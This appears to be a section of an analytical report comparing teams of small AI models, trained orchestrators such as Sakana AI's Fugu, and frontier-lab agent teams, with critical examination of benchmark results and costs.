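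None of the gain required a team. Nearly all the harnesses sorted questions by type and forced answers into a strict format, and about half included code that solved some questions outright. Only three of the 57 used voting. A harness designed by humans still did better, at 93.9%. The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gained less, from 76.1% to 87.1%, and did slightly worse on two benchmarks where it was already good.

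This is a practical way to save money, because a company pays to use the frontier model once for the design and then uses the small model for every question. But the system still depends on a frontier model, which someone has to call again when the tasks change.

### Five small models and Claude Fable 5

In the GitHub repository *GVS5H*, slee-persis claims that five Qwen3.8-27B models match Claude Fable 5 on hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and promises coding at Fable 5's level for a fifth of the price. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) of the firm Persis Capital wrote the accompanying paper, also titled *GVS5H*.

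One copy of the model reads the problem and writes a plan, and a second copy lists possible approaches and pitfalls without writing a solution. The manager then picks one task at a time, and a fresh copy carries it out and rewrites the shared notes and the program. Where possible, the harness runs the program on the problem's public sample tests and reports any failure to the manager. This loop can run for up to ten rounds. The copies work one after another, and a problem takes between six and seven calls on average, so "five models" is only a loose description.

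The sample was the 100 most recent hard problems, with five attempts at the whole set. Costs are for one attempt at all 100.

| System | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, one call | 90.4% | $61.11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, one call | 66.8% | $18.95 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, team | 92.4% | $47.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, team | 88.0% | $11.71 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next, team | 93.0% | $5.76 |

The Qwen3.8-27B team matched Fable 5, with a two-point difference that could easily be chance, but it cost 78% as much, not a fifth. The one-fifth figure is for the team of GPT-5.6 Terra copies, which scored 2.4 points lower than Fable 5. Qwen3.8 Flash Next, a model with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active at a time, gave the best result for the money. It matched Fable 5 at 9% of the cost, but the repository's headline leaves this result out.

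The comparison isn't equal, though, because Fable 5 got one call per problem and couldn't run its program, while the teams could test their programs on 73 of the 100 problems and try again. Gao and colleagues say they left Fable 5 out of the loop because of its price. They tried Claude Opus 5 in an earlier version without the tests, and its score rose from 88% to 95% in a single pass. Fable 5 would probably improve in the loop as well.

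Part of the gain also came from preventing runaway reasoning. Working alone, Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit of 128,000 output tokens in 150 of 500 attempts, and in one longer run it repeated the same sentence 7,743 times. In 35 attempts it produced no code, and the team solved 28 of those, which accounts for 5.6 of the 25.6 points gained. Better training can also prevent runaway reasoning, without a team of fresh contexts.

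The ranking also depends on regrading. With LiveCodeBench's own grader, Fable 5 scored 87.4% and the Qwen3.8-27B team scored 84.4%. Gao and colleagues found that the grader repeatedly gave some programs the first line of input, and that it accepted only one answer for each of four problems that have several correct ones. The corrections look justified, and Fable 5 gained less from them because its programs never read input in the affected way.

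Someone checking the result independently would first regrade the public stored programs. They would then give Fable 5 the same sample tests and a second attempt. As another baseline, they would call the small model two or three separate times, which costs about as much as running the team, and use the sample tests to choose between the programs. They would also need problems newer than all the models, and larger coding tasks. On 21 coding tasks with three runs each, Ruby on Rails (2026) measured 76% for Qwen3.8-27B alone and 90% for Fable 5, but did not test the team.

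The stronger single model is also getting cheaper. In the same test, Fable 5.1 solved 92% for $75, while Fable 5 had cost $146. That $71 drop is larger than the Qwen3.8-27B team's saving, though not larger than Flash Next's.

### What a checker is worth

Programming suits weak teams because a computer can test the result at almost no cost. Suppose a weak model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and a strong model in 80%, and the weak one costs a tenth as much. The system submits the first answer that passes a check. If the check is perfect and attempts are independent, the chance of success after $k$ attempts is

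$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.2$, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds 83% of the time. The weak model therefore succeeds more often than a single attempt by the strong model, for at most 80% of the price.

Now suppose the checker passes every correct answer but also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. An attempt passes with probability $q=p+(1-p)f$, and only a share $p/q$ of the passing answers are right, so the chance of success is

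$$\frac{p}{q}\left[1-(1-q)^k\right].$$

| Wrong answers that pass | Weak model, 8 attempts | Weak model, unlimited attempts | Strong model, 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 100% | 96% |
| 1% | 81% | 96% | 96% |
| 10% | 66% | 71% | 94% |
| 30% | 45% | 45% | 91% |

The weak model produces four wrong answers for every right one, so even a fairly good checker lets many wrong answers through. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, the weak model's accuracy can't exceed 71%, no matter how many attempts it makes. The same checker's mistakes barely affect the strong model, which produces few wrong answers.

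Sampling also doesn't help with problems the weak model never solves. If the model succeeds in 40% of attempts on half the problems and never on the other half, its average success rate is still 20%, but even with a perfect checker it can solve at most 50% of the problems.

The best recent evidence for teams of small models comes from tasks with a good checker. In *Diversity over Scale*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested a team of five models on 22 machine-learning competitions. Each model came from a different company and had 8 to 12 billion parameters. In each of 200 rounds, every model tried to improve the best program so far, a scorer ran the attempts on practice data, and the best one became the next starting point. All five models also saw a list of recent crashes.

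The team removed 38.1% of the starting program's error on the final test. Llama 3.3 70B, working alone in the same loop, removed 12.4%, and the larger Qwen 3.5 122B removed 41.4%. The team cost $1.42 per competition, compared with $1.90 for the 122B model. Alone, Ministral 8B wrote working programs only 8% of the time, yet it contributed 21% of the team's improvement. Its bad programs did little harm because each used only one inexpensive call and the scorer discarded it.

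But the 70B model was easier to beat than its size suggests, since it did no better than Llama 3.1 8B. The team's lead over its own best member, Qwen 3.5 9B, was not statistically significant, even though the team wrote five times as many programs. The team won medals in 4 of the 22 competitions, while Nananukul and Kejriwal note that the best agents with frontier models win medals in up to 80%, given 12 to 24 hours per attempt. A separate test, on speeding up a program for a simulated chip, is better evidence for diversity. The team cut the running time by 8% to 11%, while no member working alone cut it by more than 0.01%.

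Without a checker, the advantage mostly disappears. On medical questions, *From Small to Large* (2026) found that a majority vote of twelve models scored 88.0%, while the best single model scored 88.3% at about a tenth of the cost. The best committee of four scored 89.4%, but the researchers could identify it only after seeing the answers.

A capable judge can partly replace a test when the requirements are explicit. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash checked whether small models had followed all the instructions in a prompt and gave feedback on what to correct. The best team scored 5.81 points above the strongest single model and cost less than GPT-5.4. As with the harnesses, some of the team's ability may have come from the judge.

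### Specialists trained for one field

Models that are weak in general but very strong in one field are closer to what the patchwork hypothesis describes. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a chip for running language models, cites an 8B model that was trained to choose among more than ten thousand software tools and outperformed a 402B model at that task. It also cites an estimate that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that three open agent frameworks make to large models.

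Programming contests show how much training and checking each contribute. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 informatics olympiad from 130 points to 291, and repeated refinement raised it to 468, enough for gold. A specialist model with 550 billion parameters later attempted the 2026 olympiad's problems under the human contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

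Specialized systems can also beat stronger general models outside programming. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes adapting the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to a customer's tasks by improving its training data, harness and weights. The adapted system fully completed 40.5% of a set of legal tasks, against 18.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, at about a seventh of the cost. On finance and law questions, it scored 66.0% against 55.4%, at a quarter of the cost. Noeri sells this service and ran the tests itself. It also tuned its system to each kind of task, so a fairer comparison would use Opus 5.5 in a harness tuned with the same effort.

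DeepSeek V4.1 Flash isn't small either, with 552 billion total parameters. Like the olympiad models, Noeri's specialists began as broad end-to-end trained models and then got extra training for one field. They are good evidence that a specialist can beat a frontier model in its own field, at least where someone can score the work and train against that score. But developers had already chosen the tasks for each of these specialists, while a patchwork system would also have to choose a specialist for each new task, combine results when a task crosses fields, and handle tasks that none of its specialists trained for.

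## Trained orchestrators that combine frontier models

For its commercial product Fugu, Sakana AI trains an orchestrator to coordinate rival companies' models and leaves those models unchanged.

The two versions of Fugu from June 2026 are the best documented. The basic Fugu gives each request to one worker model, while Fugu-Ultra can have several contribute to an answer. Comparing them can help show how much of any advantage a team has comes from choosing the right model and how much comes from having models work together.

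### How Fugu chooses a worker

In the basic version of Fugu, described in Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), a small language model first reads the request and computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. Normally, a language model uses a hidden state to predict the next token. Fugu adds a selection head, a second component that takes a hidden state and outputs a score for each worker. These scores determine which worker gets the request. Choosing a worker adds little delay because the small model doesn't have to write any text.

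Training changes very few of the small model's parameters. Any weight matrix $W$ can be factored as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains scaling factors. Training adjusts only the selection head and the scaling factors of some matrices, keeping $U$ and $V$ fixed.

The first stage of training uses questions with known answers. Every worker attempts every question several times. If $\bar r_{i,j}$ is worker $j$'s average score on question $i$, the orchestrator should choose that worker with probability

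$$p_i(j)=\frac{\exp(\bar r_{i,j}/\tau)}{\sum_{j'}\exp(\bar r_{i,j'}/\tau)}.$$

This formula is a softmax, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly it favours the best worker. Suppose three workers solve a question in 90%, 60% and 30% of attempts. With $\tau=0.3$, their target probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training moves the head's probabilities towards these targets. A label naming only the best worker would give the head no information about how close the others came.

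Single questions don't test how well a model works inside a coding tool. Sakana AI found that some models plan well but are unreliable when they edit files or respond to errors. The second stage therefore uses whole tasks from environments such as Claude Code and Codex. Fugu chooses a worker at every turn, and the reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.

A single reward after many turns of work by closed models says little about which choice was good. The training method, sep-CMA-ES, avoids this problem by trying out whole versions of the orchestrator. It starts from the current parameters $\theta_t$ and creates a set of variants,

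$$\theta^{(k)}=\theta_t+\sigma_t D_t z^{(k)},$$

where $z^{(k)}$ is random noise, $\sigma_t$ is the overall step size and $D_t$ gives each parameter its own scale. Each variant runs the tasks several times. The method then ranks the variants by success rate, moves $\theta$ to a weighted average of the best ones and repeats. The search is practical because there are so few parameters. Sakana also found it much more stable than supervised training on the same tasks.

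### How Fugu-Ultra plans a workflow

Fugu-Ultra's orchestrator reads the request and writes a workflow of up to five steps. Each step contains a subtask in plain language, the worker that should do it, and an access list of the earlier answers that worker may read.

Sakana AI gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a question about the strategy game Heroes of Might & Magic III. Fugu-Ultra sent the question to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 separately, then gave both answers to a second instance of Gemini. The first Gemini instance had used the wrong defence value for a character, and GPT-5.5 had misapplied a rule. The second Gemini instance combined the correct parts of both answers into a correct one, which a system that could only choose between the two answers could not have done.

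The orchestrator learned to write workflows by reinforcement learning. A workflow earns 0 if the software can't parse it, 0.5 if it runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. Training uses the group comparison described earlier, applied here to several workflows for the same question. It converts each reward $r_i$ into

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If four workflows receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their values of $A_i$ are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first workflow more likely and the last less likely. The reward does not include cost, so a correct answer earns the same amount whether it took five calls or one.

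The access lists also keep workers from copying each other. Any worker can use tools, for example to edit files, and the first to do so tends to set the direction for every worker that sees its work. Within a workflow, Fugu-Ultra hides each worker's tool calls from the others unless the access list allows them to be seen. In later workflows in the same conversation, workers can see the earlier tool calls, so they don't have to rediscover the same files.

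### The June results

Sakana AI compared both versions with three of the models in Fugu's pool, each at its highest reasoning setting. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
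| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 87.8 | 88.5 | 85.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 84.8 | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (without tools) | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.1 | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 60.1 | 58.7 |
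| τ³ Banking (customer conversations) | 20.6 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 67.7 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| MRCRv2 (retrieval from long text) | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 93.6 |

Fugu-Ultra beat all three workers on seven of the 11 benchmarks, tied for first on τ³ Banking, and lost to at least one worker on SciCode, Long Context Reasoning and MRCRv2. Its clearest wins are in coding. Its lead over Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam is five questions out of 2,500, and its lead over Gemini on GPQA Diamond is two or three out of 198.

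The choice of workers mostly followed their known strengths. GPT-5.5 got the largest share of the work on Terminal-Bench, and Gemini got the largest share on GPQA Diamond. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fugu-Ultra sent mathematics mainly to GPT-5.5, and chemistry and biology mainly to Gemini.

Sakana also ran a longer test called AutoResearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps the changes that help. Each system ran 123 experiments over about 14 hours and repeated the whole process three times. The score is in bits per byte, a measure of how badly the small model predicts new text, so lower is better. The three single models were again Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but Sakana doesn't say which of them is Model A, B or C.

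| System | Average of three runs | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra | 0.9774 | 0.0019 | 0.9748 |
| Model C | 0.9781 | 0.0011 | 0.9766 |
| Model B | 0.9793 | 0.0025 | 0.9758 |
| Model A | 0.9822 | 0.0017 | 0.9799 |

Fugu-Ultra's lead over Model C is 0.0007, less than half the standard deviation of its own runs, and three runs are too few to establish that it is better. Sakana AI also says Fugu-Ultra is more consistent. It was more consistent than Model B, but Model C was the most consistent of the four.

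The gap was much larger on a task involving classical Japanese letters, whose writers scattered the characters across the page. Each system wrote a program to recover the reading order and improved it with the same search procedure. On 25 letters, Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1, the best single model's scored 0.642 and the basic Fugu's scored 0.473. Fugu-Ultra's lead may reflect a real benefit of workflows, but it may also have used more computation, because it can call several models each time it proposes a program.

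### Problems with the comparison

Most of the workers' scores in the June table come from their developers or from public leaderboards, while Sakana AI measured Fugu's scores itself. This matters most on LiveCodeBench. In an April table from Sakana AI, the beta version of Fugu-Ultra scored 93.2%, against 92.4% for the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Fugu-Ultra again scored 93.2%, but the best worker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 88.5%, so Fugu-Ultra's lead grew from 0.8 points to 4.7.

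Gemini 3.1 had scored 90.3% in the April table, so the source of the baseline matters. The June baselines come from Vals AI. Before its own runs, Sakana AI fixed a fault in the testing software that made some correct programs fail when they read their input. If the software behind the baselines still had a similar fault, the workers were graded more harshly than Fugu. The SciCode comparison may have the same problem, because Sakana updated three software libraries that had caused correct solutions to fail, but took the workers' scores from an existing leaderboard.

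On SWE-Bench Pro, the comparison may instead be biased against Fugu-Ultra. Fugu-Ultra ran in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple harness, while the workers' scores are the ones their developers published. The April table lists Gemini 3.1 at 48.4% in mini-swe-agent, but the June table uses Google's own figure of 54.2%. That 5.8-point difference is larger than Fugu-Ultra's 4.5-point lead over Opus 4.8. If Opus also does worse in the simple harness, Fugu-Ultra's true lead is larger than the table shows.

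LiveCodeBench Pro is a cleaner test because Sakana AI ran the worker models itself. Fugu-Ultra scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.5, and the basic Fugu scored 0.6 points lower.

Even there, no worker got as many calls as Fugu-Ultra. A fair comparison would give GPT-5.5 five calls, four to attempt the problem and one to choose the best attempt. Without that baseline, we can't credit the 2.4 points to teamwork under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for unequal comparisons. This objection largely doesn't apply to the basic Fugu, which uses only one worker at a time.

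There is little independent evidence. Build Fast with AI's *Fugu Ultra Review* (2026), published by a company that sells AI courses, said in July that nobody had independently confirmed the scores. It also relays reports from early testers that interactive graphics tasks took around 30 minutes and that the results did not match those of Claude Fable 5. The review doesn't name the testers, so their reports are weak evidence about quality, but they raise the issue of delay, which the benchmark table leaves out.

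Outside testers can measure Fugu's accuracy, but they can't easily find out where it comes from, because Sakana AI treats the choice of worker models as proprietary and doesn't tell customers which ones handled a request.

### Later versions and newer rivals

Fugu-Ultra v1.1 followed in July. According to Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*, newer worker models raised its scores by up to 7.9 points, and it beat Claude Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning tasks without that model in its pool. The advantage of a modular system that Sakana emphasises most is that Fugu can add better models when other companies release them.

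Sakana AI expects to spend about two weeks training and testing Fugu each time a new frontier model comes out. Customers can exclude particular models from the basic Fugu, but not from Fugu-Ultra or the cheaper Fugu Max, which use a pool of models that only Sakana can change.

A specialised version, Fugu Cyber, scored 86.9% on CyberGym and 72.1% on CTI-REALM, two security benchmarks. Sakana AI describes these results as comparable to those of specialised frontier models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber.

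Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (September 2026) announced the current versions. Ultra v2 came first or tied for first on five of the eight benchmarks Sakana tested it on: DeepSWE, Toolathon, Chartography, GDP.pdf and SWEFish. It scored 74.3 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. SWEFish is an internal benchmark based on Sakana's own coding work, so outsiders can't check that result.

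Ultra v2 scored 48.3 on Chartography, a test of reading charts and other visual data, compared with 29.5 for Claude Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5. Ultra v2's pool did not include Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. If every worker in the pool is weaker than Fable 5 at this task, the workers must have achieved something together that none could do alone. But Sakana AI says only which three models are missing from the pool, and one of the workers may be very good at charts. Better tools for handling images could also explain the gap.

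Fugu Max uses a larger pool that includes many open-weight and specialised models. It had the best overall score on six benchmarks, including SWEFish again. Its competitors were frontier models in a similar price range, so the result doesn't establish that it can beat the strongest models. On seven of ten benchmarks, Fugu Max extended the Pareto frontier, meaning that it offered a combination of price and quality that none of the single models in the comparison could match.

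A stronger single model can quickly overtake an orchestrator. In June, Sakana AI described Fugu-Ultra as standing "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Claude Fable 5, but Build Fast with AI gives Fable 5's score on SWE-Bench Pro as 80.3%, 6.6 points higher than Fugu-Ultra's. Orchestration had added 4.5 points to Opus 4.8's score, but Fable 5, which Anthropic released less than two weeks after Opus 4.8, scored 11.1 points higher than Opus without orchestration.

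Frontier models have advanced again since September. In early December, Sakana AI still listed Ultra v2, with a training cutoff of August 28, as its current flagship. Its published comparison predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it doesn't show whether Fugu is still competitive with the best single models. Fable 5.2's 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and Fugu-Ultra's 50.0% aren't directly comparable, because Fable 5.2 had tools and Fugu-Ultra didn't, and Fugu-Ultra's workers in June were much older models.

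### Other orchestrators

Fugu grew out of two Sakana AI research systems. In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small coordinator with the same evolutionary method. The coordinator chooses a model and gives it a role: a Thinker plans, a Worker carries out the task and a Verifier checks the result. *TRINITY* scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench. Sakana AI dropped the roles from the basic version of Fugu to make its decisions simpler and faster.

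Fugu-Ultra is based on the Conductor, which Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*. The Conductor is a 7-billion-parameter model that writes workflows with subtasks, workers and access lists. It scored 83.9% on LiveCodeBench and 87.5% on GPQA Diamond. Both systems used older workers than Fugu does, so their lower scores don't mean that their methods are worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored higher than either system in both of Sakana's LiveCodeBench tables, although the problem sets may differ.

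Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) used NVIDIA's ToolOrchestra method to train an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that can call tools, small specialist models and large general ones. Its reward depends on the result, the cost and the user's preferences. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. The two-point gain is small, but the saving suggests that an orchestrator can learn when it doesn't need an expensive model, which Fugu-Ultra's reward doesn't encourage.

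Other products combine models without training an orchestrator to make each choice. Nous Research, for example, offers mixture-of-agents presets, which are preset combinations of models. Sakana AI argues that when one fixed model always writes the final answer, the system struggles to outperform that model outside the model's areas of strength. Fugu-Ultra can change which model writes the final answer from question to question. It used Gemini for the game question described earlier and GPT-5.5 for a geometry problem where Gemini and Opus disagreed about one number. GPT-5.5 rederived the number and found the error.

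### Choosing a model or combining several

The June table allows a rough estimate of how much each source contributes. The averages below give all 11 benchmarks equal weight.

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 for everything | 70.5 |
| Basic Fugu | 71.9 |
| Best single worker for each benchmark | 72.8 |
| Fugu-Ultra | 74.4 |

Fugu-Ultra's average is 3.9 points higher than that of GPT-5.5, which has the highest average of the three workers. Anyone who knows which worker is best on each benchmark could get about 60% of that gain by using only that worker. The remaining 1.5 points come from choosing a worker for each question, making extra calls and combining answers. The table's problems with baselines also affect this estimate. If Fugu-Ultra's true lead on LiveCodeBench is closer to April's 0.8 points than June's 4.7, the remainder falls to about 1.2.

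Some of that remainder also comes from choosing the right worker for each question. On LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, the basic Fugu beat every worker while giving each question to just one of them. Fugu-Ultra's workflows added 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench and nothing on GPQA Diamond. A system that only selects can't solve a question that all its workers fail, but these workers fail on different questions often enough for good selection to help. This is some evidence that rival frontier models make a better pool than copies of one model, though the doubts about the LiveCodeBench baselines apply here too.

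Fugu-Ultra beat the basic Fugu by 14.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 7.0 on MRCRv2, but by an average of only 0.6 on the other nine benchmarks. The two large gaps are poor evidence that collaboration helped, because the basic Fugu scored well below the best worker on both. On SWE-Bench Pro, the basic Fugu scored 59.0%, close to GPT-5.5's 58.6% and far below the 69.2% that Opus 4.8 scored alone. A weak choice of worker, or the simpler harness, could explain much of that gap.

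The best evidence of real collaboration comes from long coding tasks. In one SWE-Bench Pro problem, Opus traced an error through the server's code without finding the cause. Fugu-Ultra then passed the problem to GPT-5.5 for a fresh look, which revealed a timing fault in the client, the program on the user's side. Opus used this finding to write the correct fix. On Terminal-Bench, the basic Fugu also combined models by switching between them from turn to turn. GPT-5.5 did most of the building, and Opus took over at difficult points in the debugging. Fugu scored 2.0 points higher than GPT-5.5 alone, and Fugu-Ultra scored 3.9 points higher.

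Sakana AI selected these examples and doesn't say how often such exchanges change the result. The figures suggest that most of Fugu's advantage comes from choosing the right model, and that collaboration adds less, mainly in long coding tasks. A direct test would be to train the same orchestrator with Opus 4.8 as its only worker and let it use all five steps. With no other model to choose, any gain over one call to Opus would have to come from the workflow and the extra computation.

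## Agent teams built by the frontier labs themselves

Sakana AI builds its teams from other companies' models, and those companies now also sell teams built from their own models. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both coding products, let a main agent start subagents and combine their work. Moonshot AI offers a swarm mode in its Kimi app.

The agent team in these products usually consists of copies of one frontier model, so a customer doesn't have to choose between a frontier model and a multi-agent system. The lab can also train that model to manage the copies.

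### How a lead agent delegates

According to *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, a lead agent that creates a subagent sets its role, the model that runs it, the tools it may use and the context it starts with. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The subagent starts with a message from the lead explaining the job, instead of the lead's conversation. It works on the same files as the lead and reports back when it finishes, and the lead may then give it more work. Codex forbids the lead from creating subagents by default, but a user can allow it by adding one sentence to the request.

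In Kimi's swarm, the lead agent gets only the relevant results from each subagent, not the full record of its searches and tool calls, so it can't see what a subagent left out. Shared files reduce this problem in coding, because the lead can open and test the program. A subagent that reads forty web pages gives the lead nothing similar to check unless it saves its notes.

The lead also has to work out what each subagent needs to know. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in 33 commercial models. Each of its 110 scenarios has two to six roles, such as a dispatcher, a coder and a reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information. The model must give each role exactly the pieces it needs, first by listing the pieces' numbers and then, in a separate test, by writing the prompts. One piece is a distractor that no role needs, such as advice on formatting prompts.

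The average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 passed 62.0% of the tests and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol only 35.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 did poorly despite its strength in coding. The scoring is strict, since one unnecessary piece of information in one prompt fails the whole answer. Sun and colleagues didn't run the subagents, so we don't know how often these mistakes would have spoiled the work. But GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score suggests that this skill doesn't always improve with newer models.

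### Fifty web applications

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026) tested teams of this kind on realistic projects. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, both as a single agent and as a team of agents, at medium and maximum reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much the model thinks). Other agents then tested each application by clicking through it in a browser. The score is the share of tests an application passed, averaged over all 50 applications.

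The lead could run up to five subagents at once, and the subagents couldn't start their own. The lead had a short instruction to split the work into independent parts, delegate each one, and then integrate and check the result. Teams and single agents received the same task prompt and were graded the same way. A web application divides naturally into parts such as a database and a user interface, and mistakes in connecting those parts lower the score directly.

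| Model and effort | Score alone | Score as a team | Difference in points (95% interval) | Cost per app, alone | Cost per app, team | Median time, alone | Median time, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 min | 11.9 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 min | 27.6 min |
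| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 min | 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 min | 174.1 min |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it remained so after correcting for the four comparisons. Kim and colleagues found that teams stop helping once a single agent scores 45%, yet Sol improved even though it scored far above that alone. Their threshold, however, refers to whole tasks solved.

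The other three results don't rule out a benefit from teams. The interval for Opus at maximum effort, for example, includes a gain of eight points. Each of the eight setups ran only once, and Vals AI warns that the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

A customer using Sol at medium effort can raise the score with either a team or more reasoning. The team adds 7.3 points for $1.85 per application, or about 25 cents per point. Maximum effort adds 11.4 points for $3.60, or about 32 cents per point. Going from the medium-effort team to the maximum-effort single agent adds 4.1 points for another $1.75, or 43 cents per point.

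The team is therefore only a slightly cheaper way to get a moderate improvement. Running the single agent at maximum effort on a random half of the applications and at medium effort on the rest would cost about as much as the team and score about 83.3% on average, 1.6 points lower. An effort level between medium and maximum might match the team, but Vals AI didn't test one. The team's clearer advantage is speed, since it took 11.9 minutes at medium effort and the single agent took 38.4 minutes at maximum effort.

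Switching to a better model was even better value. Opus alone at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, higher than any Sol setup and cheaper than Sol alone at maximum effort. It scored 6.6 points more than Sol's medium-effort team for an extra $1.01, or about 15 cents per point, but took eight minutes longer. The maximum-effort Opus team's extra points were the most expensive, at about $29 each if its 3.4-point gain over the single agent is real.

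### Why the teams cost so much

Every call sends the agent's whole context to the model again. The provider can reuse its earlier computation for the part that hasn't changed, and it charges a lower price for those tokens, called cached input. Vals AI found that cached input accounted for most of the extra cost of teams. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and the lead agent read 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

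It may seem that dividing the work would reduce this re-reading. If a context starts with $s$ tokens and grows by $g$ tokens after each call, then $n$ calls read a total of

$$ns+\frac{g\,n(n-1)}{2}.$$

Suppose the specification takes up 10,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000. One agent that makes 100 calls reads 5.95 million tokens. Five subagents that make 20 calls each read only 1.95 million in total, because their contexts stay shorter. But if each of the five makes 100 calls, they read 29.75 million, five times as many as the single agent.

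Opus's team read more than four times as many cached tokens as the single agent, so its subagents probably did much more work in total. This fits how its lead usually organised the project. It wrote a shared contract for how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves, and each needed its own copy of the specification. Sol's lead divided the application within the first few minutes and tested the result itself.

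This also explains why Sol's team saved almost 11 minutes at maximum effort, while Opus's team took 2.3 times as long as the single agent. Each wave of Opus's team could start only after the previous one finished. One Opus team ran out of time while still checking its work, at an estimated cost of $189.

### Getting the same gain without a team

Lyu and colleagues asked what subagents contribute that a single agent lacks. They used Codex to build whole programs and scored the results with tests that the agents couldn't see. In ProgramBench, one of their two benchmarks, the agent has a working copy of the program it must rebuild, so it can compare its own program's output with the original's.

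On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well. A smaller study with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code had similar results.

The gain was larger on ProgramBench's hard tasks, partly because teams checked their work more. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped once its own checks passed, even if many of the hidden tests still failed. On the atlas task, it passed 47% of the hidden tests, compared with 77% when it had subagents. When Lyu and colleagues told the single agent to examine the original program thoroughly before starting, it passed 75%. The later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% without that instruction, and subagents added only 2 points. As with other scaffolds, newer models could do much of what the team did on their own.

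Subagents also benefit from starting with an empty conversation. Lyu and colleagues ran single agents and teams on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours of agent time. As its conversation grew, the single agent kept making small changes to the same code with little improvement. When a new session took over the code with an empty conversation, it made faster early progress on all three tasks, and restarting an agent this way doesn't require a team.

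Teams also wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions. On one task, the single agent put nearly all its code in one file, and the team scored clearly higher at equal cost. Where the single agent divided its code into modules, the team's lead was small or the single agent won. Lyu and colleagues observed this pattern but didn't test it by telling a single agent to write modular code. The long team runs with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $500 on average, while a run that ended when the agent stopped on its own cost less than $20.

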